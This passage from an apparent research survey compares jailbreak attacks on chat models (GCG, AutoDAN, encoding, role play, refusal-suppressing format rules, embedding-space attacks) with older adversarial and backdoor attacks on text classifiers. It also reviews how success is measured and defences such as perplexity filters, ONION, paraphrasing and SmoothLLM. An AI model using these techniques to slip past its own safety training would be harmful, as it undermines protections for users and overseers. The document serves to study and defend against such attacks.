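| The same search, starting from DAN | 41.5% |
| With a language model rewriting the candidates | 56.2% |
| With a separate search over individual words | 60.8% |
| GCG, for comparison | 45.4% |

In a separate test with 100 requests, the researchers replaced the language model's initial rewriting with random synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. The success rate was 33%, compared with 51% when the language model did the initial rewriting.

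The finished prompts also read much more like ordinary text than GCG's did. Their average perplexity on Llama 2 was 54, compared with 1,028 for GCG's. Prompts built on Llama 2 succeeded on 65.8% of requests to GPT-3.5 but only 0.8% of those to GPT-4.

AutoDAN takes its loss, its set of harmful requests and most of its list of refusal phrases from GCG. Its link to the older genetic attack is much less clear. Liu and colleagues don't cite Alzantot and colleagues, or either of the paraphrase attacks. They cite a 2020 re-evaluation of word-substitution attacks, including the genetic one, but only to support the point that gibberish has no meaning. They also mention, as concurrent work, a jailbreak by Lapid and others that used genetic search and came out a month earlier.

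Genetic algorithms are a standard method in computer science, so jailbreak researchers could easily have taken them from a textbook. The reference list contains no evidence that they got the idea from work on text classifiers, but without an account from the researchers, we can't conclude that they rediscovered it.

### Two ways for refusal training to fail

Both the poetry study and AutoDAN cite an explanation of jailbreaks from July 2023. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that refusal training fails for two reasons. (Alexander Wei, the first author, is not the Wei who introduced instruction tuning.)

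One proposed cause of successful jailbreaks is mismatched generalization. A developer first trains a model on an enormous range of text, then trains it to refuse using a much smaller set of examples. The model can therefore understand many forms of request that its refusal training never covered. Verse may be one of them, which is how *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up to the poetry study, explains the result.

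Wei and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a standard computer encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. When both the request and the reply were encoded, GPT-4 answered 34% of harmful requests, compared with 3% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, and most of its other replies were unclear because it could not read the encoding. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was more capable, and the same may be true of GPT-5 with verse.

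Iyyer and colleagues had made part of this diagnosis in 2018, when they blamed narrow training data for classifiers' failures on unfamiliar grammar. But a classifier that mislabels a paraphrase has failed to recognise what the text means, whereas a chat model that gives a useful answer to a disguised request has understood it and failed only to refuse. Wei and colleagues also list replacing a sensitive word with a synonym, such as "pilfer" for "steal", as an example of mismatched generalization. Earlier textual attacks used the same kind of word substitution, though Wei and colleagues don't report a separate success rate for it.

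The other cause, competing objectives, comes from training a model to do several things at once. Wei and colleagues point to InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning aimed to maximise a quantity of roughly this form:

*r* − β*D* + γ*P*

Here *r* is the score that a second model gives the response, *D* measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and *P* measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights β and γ set how much *D* and *P* count. Safety training can raise *r*, but *r* also rewards helpfulness, and the other terms hold the model close to its earlier behaviour. An attacker can exploit this by writing a prompt in which a refusal would break a harmless-looking instruction or be a very unlikely continuation of the text.

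One experiment, which used only 32 harmful requests, added rules about the form of the answer that left little room for a normal refusal. GPT-4 then answered eight of the requests (25%). When the researchers reversed the rules, it answered none, so the effect came from what the rules said and not merely from the extra text.

Combining techniques worked much better. The best combination for each model succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. On a new set of 317 requests, at least one of the top three attacks worked for 96% of the requests to GPT-4 and 99% of those to Claude.

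Claude's results also show how narrow refusal training can be. A popular role-play prompt worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play. Claude refused even a harmless request presented in that way, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

These experiments are consistent with both proposed causes but don't prove either. Wei and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models, and the strongest attacks combined the two causes, so the attacks' success doesn't isolate the effect of either. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) has the same problem because its evidence for mismatched generalization also comes from combined attacks. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent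 hypothesis and says that researchers still don't sufficiently understand why safeguards fail.

### What the theory of classifiers left out

In the older theory, as Qi and colleagues stated it, an adversarial example changes features of a text that are irrelevant to the task, such as style, and preserves the relevant ones, such as sentiment. Mismatched generalization fits this description fairly well, because the form of a request should not affect whether a model refuses it.

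Jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives do not fit the idea of an attack through irrelevant features. The user's instructions are a chat model's task, and the model has been trained to follow instructions such as a request to play a character. Wei and colleagues cite two surveys of adversarial examples and then draw a similar distinction, writing that jailbreaks "aim to elicit unsafe capabilities rather than cause model errors".

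Role play depends on this difference. It asks the model to speak as a character who supposedly doesn't have to follow the model's usual rules, which a classifier that can only output "positive" or "negative" can't do.

Long conversations also had no counterpart in the earlier research. The classifiers under attack labeled one text at a time and kept no memory of it. A chat model's next reply depends on everything said so far, including its own earlier replies, so an attacker can approach a forbidden subject gradually. Theories about how far one input may move from another don't cover a sequence of messages that are each harmless.

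Attacks written by another language model have a partial precedent. Attacks in 2020 used BERT to suggest replacement words, and a system based on GPT-2 wrote the restyled reviews in 2021. Those programs produced variants of a fixed text and checked the classifier's label. A modern language model can use the text of a refusal to work out what prompted it and try a different approach. This would not have worked against a classifier whose output included no explanation.

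### People against programs

Rando and colleagues claim that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do. The opposite was true in research on images, because a program could follow the gradient to a worse input than any person would think of. They argue that the most successful jailbreaks use things like a persona, a long conversation or social pressure, and that nobody has a formula for these that a program could optimize. If they are right, developers cannot measure a model's worst-case behavior just by running an attack program.

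The only source cited for this claim is a 2024 study in which people attacked models over several turns of conversation. Having several turns gives people an advantage over any program that must succeed with one message, even if they are no better at writing prompts.

Results from 2023 give the claim some support for commercial models. The best hand-designed combination in *Jailbroken* succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4, while GCG's four suffixes together reached 46.9% and AutoDAN's prompts reached 0.8%. The three studies used different requests and different ways of judging success, and not all tested the same version of GPT-4, but the gap is wide. GCG and AutoDAN also had to build their attacks on other models. On Llama 2, where it had access to the model's probabilities, AutoDAN did far better than the hand-written prompt it started from, but that prompt was fixed, and a person could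 have revised it.

People also seem to do better than machines in the more recent poetry study, but the two worked under different conditions. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time and machine-written ones 43%. Against Claude Opus 4.1, the rates were 35% and 5%. The two sets contained different requests, and the researchers had selected the 20 hand-written poems, while the program made one attempt at each of 1,200 requests and got no feedback. A fair comparison would give both the same requests and the same number of attempts.

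The AI agents in the 2026 *Claudini* experiment improved search methods, but they did not compete with people, so the result doesn't test the claim directly.

Rando and colleagues' argument is strongest against programs that work by lowering a loss. It is weaker against language models that write prompts, because a language model can write persuasively without a formula for persuasion. It can also hold a conversation, which removes the advantage that people had in the 2024 study. Even in 2023, one of the attacks in *Jailbroken* had GPT-4 choose which phrases of a request to disguise. It succeeded on 59% of requests to Claude, more than any single technique that people had designed without a model's help.

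## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

Success rates for hand-written and automated jailbreaks are hard to compare partly because researchers count successes in different ways. A successful attack must meet two conditions, and usually only one is easy to check automatically. In attacks on classifiers, a program can detect that the label has changed, but it cannot reliably tell whether the sentence still means the same thing. In jailbreaks, a program can search the chat model's answer for "I'm sorry", but checking whether the answer would help anyone do harm is much harder. Researchers studying both kinds of attack relied on the easy check and reported success rates that were too high.

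### Changed labels and changed meanings

Word-substitution attacks used automatic checks to limit changes in meaning, but the limits were loose. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined the output of TextFooler and of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack. For each attack and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one to ten crowd workers beside the original. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

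Human judgments of an attack depended on how the question was worded. Raters in earlier studies often judged how similar two texts were, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. In one TextFooler example, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also call the new version negative.

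An automatic grammar checker found that 38% of the alterations introduced errors, including some that people rarely make. Across 3,115 pairs of texts, it found "a" before a plural noun 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

Morris and colleagues built a stricter version of TextFooler without changing how it searched. They asked people which word pairs and sentence pairs matched in meaning, set the similarity thresholds based on the answers, and added a grammar checker.

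| Dataset | Success rate, original limits | Success rate, strict limits | Meaning score, original and strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41, 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05, 3.94 |
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37, 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not measured |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not measured |

The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset. The grammar checker contributed little to this drop. On MR, removing the checker raised the strict attack's success rate only from 10.6% to 11.6%, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

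Many of the classifier's original errors were real, although the changes that caused them were often larger than a swap of synonyms. Readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study gave 86% of TextFooler's texts the right label. Strict thresholds reject good replacements as well as bad ones, so the drop does not mean that 70% of the original successes were false.

The loose limits had also misled researchers about which attack was better. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than Alzantot and colleagues had for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues ran both searches under TextFooler's original limits, the genetic search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's search 91.1%, though the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries.

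### Answers without a refusal

Early jailbreak researchers often counted an attack as successful if the model's answer did not contain a stock phrase of refusal. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) print the list they used, following Zou and colleagues. Its 29 entries include "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and "Hello!".

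This rule wrongly counts a model as having refused when it gives full instructions but adds that the act is illegal, and as having complied when it changes the subject, repeats the question or produces gibberish.

A high success rate also does not necessarily show that the attack had any effect. Jain and colleagues tested Alpaca, an open model with instruction tuning but little training to refuse. Under the phrase rule, harmful requests succeeded 96% of the time with GCG and 95% of the time without any attack. On Guanaco, GCG raised the rate from 31% to 96%.

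In an invented example, a researcher attacks a model with 100 harmful requests and sorts the answers by hand. The researcher then applies three rules for success: the answer contains no refusal phrase, the answer tries to do what the user asked, or the answer gives specific information that the user could act on.

| Type of answer | Number | No refusal phrase | Tries to comply | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
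| Refuses with a stock phrase | 30 | No | No | No |
| Refuses in other words | 8 | Yes | No | No |
| Is off the subject or gibberish | 17 | Yes | No | No |
| Complies, but only vaguely | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complies in detail | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complies in detail and mentions that the act is illegal | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Success rate** | | **65%** | **45%** | **25%** |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three columns, so one paper could report 65% and another 25% for the same attack.

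Tan and colleagues found such gaps when they scored GCG's results both with the phrase rule and with GPT-4o as a model judge.

| Model and requests | No refusal phrase | GPT-4o judges the answer harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, harmful code | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful code | 80.6% | 63.4% |

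On a larger model that reasons before answering, the phrase rule was useless because the model's reasoning rarely contained the listed refusal phrases. The choice of rule could also affect which methods seem to be improvements. Tan and colleagues tried a variant of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse string to escape a dead end. On the Llama model, it raised the phrase-based success rate from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the rate as judged by GPT-4o fell from 39.9% to 37.8%. Both changes are small enough to be chance, but anyone who checked only for refusal phrases might have reported an improvement.

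### Scoring how useful an answer is

Tan and colleagues had no human ratings, so their figures show that the two rules disagree but not which is right. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had compared such rules with human judgement. It began with a claim by Yong and colleagues that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. Yong and colleagues' evidence included the opening lines of an answer about explosives. When Souly and colleagues repeated the request and read the complete answers, they found only advice such as planning the device, gathering materials and testing the result.

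"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" also found faults in the requests that researchers used for testing. In Zou and colleagues' AdvBench, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. Another collection includes a question about whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" but lists no symptoms. The StrongREJECT benchmark instead uses 313 requests that major models refuse and whose answers a person can check.

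The benchmark's evaluator scores each answer as

score = (1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2

where *refused* is 0 or 1, and a language model rates the other two from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to run from 0 to 1. In the example above, suppose each vague answer gets 2 out of 5 on both scales, or 0.25 after rescaling, and each detailed answer gets full marks. The attack's average score is then 0.30.

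To test the evaluator, five hired labellers rated 1,361 answers, which four models had given to requests disguised by 17 kinds of jailbreak. These are some of the results, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Scoring method | Average score minus people's average | Correlation with people's ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | +0.484 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.16 |
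| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's evaluator | +0.012 | 0.85 |

HarmBench, another standard benchmark, has its own classifier for judging answers. The phrase rule exaggerated the jailbreaks' success and, worse, partly reversed people's ranking of them, so a researcher who used it to choose the most dangerous attack would often have chosen the wrong one.

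Souly and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks which prevent refusals also make models less capable. They tried 37 methods on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its refusal training, so only the quality of its answers could vary. The methods that best prevented refusals in other models tended to lower the scores of Dolphin's answers, as well as GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. However, they measured refusals with the phrase rule, which counts a garbled answer as a non-refusal. A jailbreak that merely confuses models would therefore appear to prevent refusals, which may explain some of the pattern.

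Some jailbreaks produced useful answers. When the best of the 37 methods was used for each request, the average StrongREJECT score was at least 0.95 on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B.

### When an attack fools the judge

Choosing the best of many attempts also gives a judge many chances to make a mistake. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people considered many of 6,642 answers harmless after a version of StrongREJECT's evaluator had marked them all as harmful. The researchers then tested four other judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests with no attack, and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

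Souly and colleagues got good results with the same classifier, but they tested it on different kinds of answers. The 2026 sample left out everything that the first judge had marked as safe, including the obvious refusals. Judges appear to be good at discarding refusals but poor at sorting the remaining answers, so "coin flip" describes their accuracy only on those harder answers.

Long searches produce answers that an automated judge wrongly counts as successes. Best-of-N, an attack that keeps making small random changes to a request, may try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison it had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. Adding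 more judges helped less, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

A judge can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the success rate that a study should expect to report as

*t*α + *f*(1 − α)

where α is the true rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for one model, its reported rate will be 46%. If they are 90% and 30% for the other, its rate will be 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

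### One answer or 392

Even a perfect judge would not make all success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a test by Huang and colleagues in which GCG succeeded on 31% of requests to a Llama 2 model and a new method on 89%. GCG had one answer per request. The new method generated 392 answers under different settings and chose the most promising one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

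1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 98%

Comparing methods by their best result over many attempts is fair only if each method gets the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to another Llama 2 model 50 times each, with a setting that made its answers more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation of that model, also with about 50 attempts, had scored 88%. The judges were not identical, and some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the 83% is probably too high.

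Morris and colleagues identified a similar error in 2020, when they showed that TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser limits. There is little sign that the jailbreak researchers learned from Morris's work, so they may have rediscovered the problem. Souly and colleagues cite only one paper on attacking text classifiers, by Chen and colleagues, and they cite it as a source of harmful requests, probably because they confused two datasets named AdvBench.

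### Whether the problem has become harder

Rando and colleagues argue that success is now harder to define, measure and reproduce. "Harmful" has no formal definition comparable to the limits on pixel changes and the labels used in image research, so researchers use another language model as the judge, but its criteria are not formally defined either. If a developer defends a chat model with a filter that resembles the judge, the defence can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same things. People are not always reliable judges either, since few could tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

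Results are hard to reproduce because companies change their models without announcing it and add filters that outsiders can't inspect. A researcher who gets a different result a month later may not know whether the first one was wrong or the product has changed.

Attacks on text never had as clear a definition of success as attacks on images had. TextFooler's success rate on MR fell from 87% to 11% when researchers defined "the same meaning" more strictly. Some of the difficulty that Rando and colleagues attribute to chat models therefore comes from language itself, and was already present in 2019.

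Standard benchmarks have also corrected some of the worst errors. They give researchers a shared set of requests, and the better evaluators have almost none of the phrase rule's average bias, at least on the answers Souly and colleagues tested. HarmBench's classifier and one version of StrongREJECT's evaluator run on a researcher's own computer, so no company can change them between experiments. If the chat model is also open, another group can repeat the whole test.

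Benchmarks can't measure progress for commercial models, and Rando and colleagues doubt that average scores are the right measure. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case, and one rare success may matter more as models become more capable. A researcher can demonstrate such a danger with a single convincing example, without reporting a success rate. For scientific comparisons, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems with formal definitions. Zou and colleagues' exact-string task is one candidate, because nobody has to judge the answer.

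## Defences taken from text classification

Researchers judge a defence by how much it lowers an attack's success rate. Four defences proposed for chat models had counterparts in research on text classifiers: flagging improbable text, rewriting the input, voting over the outputs for randomly changed copies of the input, and training the model on attacks. Each depends on an assumption about what an attack looks like, and a jailbreak can violate these assumptions more easily than an attack that only replaces words with synonyms.

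### Flagging improbable text

A backdoor's trigger is often a stray word that doesn't fit its sentence. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to protect classifiers that might already contain a backdoor. Their program computes the perplexity of a text with GPT-2, then recomputes it with each word left out in turn. The suspicion score of word *i* is

*f*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>

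where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the perplexity of the whole text and *p*<sub>i</sub> is its perplexity without that word. The program deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and gives the rest to the classifier.

In this invented example, the sentence "The waiter brought tuba our soup quickly" has a perplexity of 310.

| Word left out | Perplexity without it | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
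| tuba | 62 | 248 |
| soup | 295 | 15 |
| quickly | 318 | −8 |

With a threshold of 50, the program would delete only "tuba".

ONION reduced the success rate of backdoors by up to 56 percentage points on average, while lowering accuracy on clean text by about one point. Against a BERT classifier of film reviews, it cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 100% to 40%. The rate fell only to 76% for Dai and Chen's attack, which uses a whole sentence as the trigger, probably because each word of a fluent sentence fits the words around it. ONION also deleted some words that were not triggers. In one review, "soccer" scored 86.90, just above the 86.88 of a real trigger in another. The researchers acknowledged that the method would be less effective against triggers that are not inserted words, such as a particular grammatical structure.

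In 2023 Jain and colleagues used perplexity to block GCG's suffixes. Their filter accepts a prompt *X* if

−(1/|*X*|) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>0:i−1</sub>) < *T*

The left side is the log perplexity, averaged over the |*X*| tokens, and *T* is the limit. A second version applies a limit to each stretch of ten tokens. Suppose a prompt has 30 ordinary tokens averaging 3 on this scale and ten random ones averaging 9. The whole prompt averages 4.5, so it would pass a limit of 5, but the ten random tokens would fail it on their own.

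Jain and colleagues set the perplexity limits just high enough to accept every plain request in AdvBench. The version that measured perplexity over ten-token windows caught all the GCG prompts against five chat models, but it also rejected about 9% of ordinary instructions, which they considered too many for a filter used alone. They suggested sending suspicious prompts to further checks instead of discarding them.

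They also tried an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Theirs added perplexity to GCG's loss:

ℒ = (1 − α) ℒ<sub>target</sub> + α ℒ<sub>ppl</sub>

With α at 0.1, the prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about a fifth passed the stricter ten-token filter. With a larger α, the suffix no longer helped. Shortening the suffix to ten tokens worked better, and about a third of the prompts then passed the ten-token filter.

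ONION and the filter from Jain and colleagues both use perplexity, but that is weak evidence of inheritance because perplexity is a standard tool. In their discussion of detection, Jain and colleagues cite work on altered images and don't mention ONION.

### Detecting replaced words

Perplexity is less useful against word substitution, where attackers choose replacements to fit the sentence. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity as a baseline, with the threshold set to flag 10% of clean texts. On news stories, the perplexity test caught 69.5% of the texts altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE, which takes its replacements from a language model.

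Their own detector, RTD-Guard, uses ELECTRA, a language model whose training includes spotting words that another model has replaced. ELECTRA picks the five most suspicious tokens, and the program masks them. It then compares the classifier's confidence in its original answer *c* before and after the masking:

*S* = (*f*(*x*)<sub>c</sub> − *f*(*x*<sup>m</sup>)<sub>c</sub>)²

Here *x*<sup>m</sup> is the masked text. In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a story about email scams. This moved the classifier's label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After masking, the classifier assigned 96% confidence to science and technology, so its confidence in world news had fallen by at least 50 points. *S* was therefore at least 0.25, well above the usual limit of 0.09.

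At the same false-alarm rate, RTD-Guard caught at least 96% of the altered texts from each of four attacks on each of three datasets. It needs only two queries to the classifier and no examples of attacks. However, the altered texts came from a standard benchmark whose attacks targeted BERT with no detector in place. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could look for replacements that ELECTRA scores as natural, and the experiments don't show how well that would work. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the idea to jailbreaks, but a jailbreak written from scratch contains no replaced words.

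### Rewriting the input

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model called T5 to undo attacks before a text reaches the classifier. An attack such as TextFooler changes a text *x* in steps, producing *x̂*<sub>1</sub>, *x̂*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The rewriter 𝒯 learns to reverse every step and to leave clean text alone:

𝒯(*x̂*<sub>i</sub>) = *x* for every *i*, and 𝒯(*x*) = *x*

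The researchers compared this defence with others for a BERT classifier and let the attacker make unlimited queries. "Attack failed" is the share of texts for which TextFooler found no successful alteration.

| Defence | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Film reviews: attack failed | News: clean accuracy | News: attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 4.8% | 94.9% | 18.2% |
| Rewriting | 92.0% | 24.0% | 94.7% | 73.0% |
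| Voting over random synonyms (SAFER) | 89.3% | 8.7% | 91.2% | 15.7% |
| Adversarial training | 88.4% | 5.7% | 94.1% | 19.1% |

The rewriter was trained on TextFooler's own output, so the test against TextFooler was a favourable one. Against BAE, the rewriter raised the share of failed attacks on film reviews only from 33.9% to 34.2%. Training on film reviews did transfer to news to some extent, raising the share of failed TextFooler attacks on the news classifier from 18.2% to 30.8%.

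To defend chat models, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt. They likened this to an image defence that encodes a picture and then reconstructs it. The paraphrase should preserve the meaning of a normal instruction but not the exact tokens of an adversarial suffix.

| Model | Request with GCG suffix | The same, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
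| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It could do little for Alpaca, which answered most harmful requests even without the suffix, though ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to paraphrase such a request. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to harmless instructions by 10 to 15%. An attacker with full access to the paraphraser could defeat the defence. With Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the researchers found a prompt that made it reproduce a ten-token attack string exactly. They expected this to be much harder if the paraphraser was secret.

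"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" tested randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This lowered GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of harmful requests with no attack added from 6% to 11%. Vicuna's refusals seem to depend partly on requests being tokenized in the usual way.

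Gupta and colleagues' rewriter is meant to recover an original text that the classifier would label correctly. A paraphrased harmful request, by contrast, is still harmful, so the chat model must still refuse it. If a jailbreak persuades through its meaning, a good paraphrase will also preserve its persuasiveness.

### Voting over random changes

Randomized smoothing replaces a model's single answer with a vote. A program makes many random variations of the input, runs the model on each and returns the most common answer. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this to word substitution by replacing words at random with synonyms:

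*g*(*x*) = the label *c* for which *P*(*f*(*z*) = *c*) is highest

Here *z* is a random variation of the text *x*, and *f* is the ordinary classifier.

The attraction of this method is that it can give a certificate, a proof that no permitted substitution will change the answer for a particular text. The proof works because variations of the altered text mostly come from the same pool as variations of the original. If *p* is the winning label's share of the vote and δ is the largest change in the pool that any permitted substitution can cause, the label is safe when

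*p* − δ > ½

Suppose that 75% of a review's variations come out as "negative" and that substitutions can change at most 10% of the variations. At least 65% of the altered review's variations must then come out as "negative". In practice, the program estimates each label's share from a sample, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

Ye and colleagues' method, SAFER, certified classifiers as large as BERT in this way, using only the classifier's outputs. But the proof holds only for texts where the vote is decisive, and only against substitutions from a fixed list of synonyms, so it doesn't cover inserted words, misspellings or synonyms missing from the list. These limits may help explain why SAFER did little to stop TextFooler in Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

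A jailbreak has no such list of permitted changes. SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence for chat models, makes random changes to the characters of a prompt, gets an answer to each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the jailbreak has worked. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, explain that its certificate applies only to a suffix that is "*k*-unstable", meaning that changing at least *k* of its characters makes the attack fail. If each changed copy has a probability α of breaking the attack, the probability that the defence succeeds with *N* copies is

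Σ<sub>t=⌈N/2⌉</sub><sup>N</sup> C(*N*, *t*) α<sup>t</sup> (1 − α)<sup>N−t</sup>

where C(*N*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* copies out of *N*. With ten copies and α at 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α at 0.2, it works only 3.3% of the time.

SmoothLLM reported that changing 10% of the characters in GCG's suffixes could reduce their success rate to below 1%. A role-play story keeps its meaning despite a few misspellings, so the probability that such changes stop the attack may be close to zero. SmoothLLM's certificate therefore covers only attacks that small character changes disrupt, unlike SAFER's, which covers every attack that replaces words only with synonyms on its list.

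Self-Denoised Smoothing has been used to defend both text classifiers and language models facing jailbreaks. It masks random words in several copies of the input, has a language model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the results. Its developers certified the classifier results against a limited number of word replacements, but for jailbreaks they reported success rates without claiming a certificate.

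Another certified defence, erase-and-check, assumes the attack is a suffix of limited length. It deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. One of those versions must be the harmful request without its suffix, so the defence detects the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects harmful requests that have no suffix. The certified accuracy was 92% with one filter and 99% with another.

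Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, got past this defence soon after its release by loosening its threat model. The proof was correct, but it applied only to a particular kind of request from the attacker. When the researchers allowed a different kind, they found an attack that the filter did not flag.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data along with the correct answers. In its strongest form, a program searches for a new attack at every step of training:

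min<sub>θ</sub> 𝔼 [ max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> ℒ(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*e* + δ), *y*) ]

The inner part finds the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss. The outer part then adjusts the weights θ to lower that loss. For text, *e* can be the word embeddings, which a program can change by tiny amounts. The method relies on the assumption that a model that withstands these small changes will also withstand those that real words can produce.

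Training classifiers on ready-made adversarial texts had limited benefits, as the table of defences against TextFooler shows. A 2019 method made the adversarial changes in embedding space, but Jain and colleagues note that it was meant to improve ordinary performance rather than resistance to attack.

Jain and colleagues found two obstacles to using adversarial training on chat models. The first was the time needed to generate attacks. A strong image attack for training needs fewer than ten gradient steps, while a single GCG string can take hours. The second was choosing which responses to train the model to give. It should answer a harmless question however an attacker rewords it, but a model trained only on refusing harmful examples soon refuses everything.

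"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" tested a limited form of adversarial training, which mixed harmful prompts written by people into ordinary instruction data. Further training Alpaca on this mixture lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but only from 96% to 95% when the requests had a GCG suffix. When the training also pushed the model away from harmful answers, the model repeated the same word over and over.

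Attacks take much less computation in embedding space. With full access to Llama-2-7B-Chat, Schwinn and colleagues changed the embeddings directly and made the model begin an agreeing reply to every harmful request they tried. The attack took an average of 8.8 passes through the model, compared with 256,000 test strings in GCG's main experiments. An attack this fast is practical inside a training loop. It also shows a weakness in the assumption, because Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on the size of their changes, whereas adversarial training normally needs one.

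Latent adversarial training alters the numbers passed between a network's layers, rather than its input, and trains the model to withstand those changes. Researchers have also tried using it to remove backdoors. Whether training alters the input or these numbers, the model may resist only the kind and size of change used in training.

### Fluent jailbreaks

Several of these defences stayed in use after 2023. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) lists perplexity filtering and paraphrasing among the proposed protections, but by then researchers had tested them on jailbreaks that read like ordinary text.

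Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and sent them to six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Even with no added defence, four of the models refused every prompt, so the averages depend mainly on the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1.

| Defence | Success on Phi-4 | Success on Granite 4.1 | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
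| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |
| Rewriting in seven ways, then voting | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |

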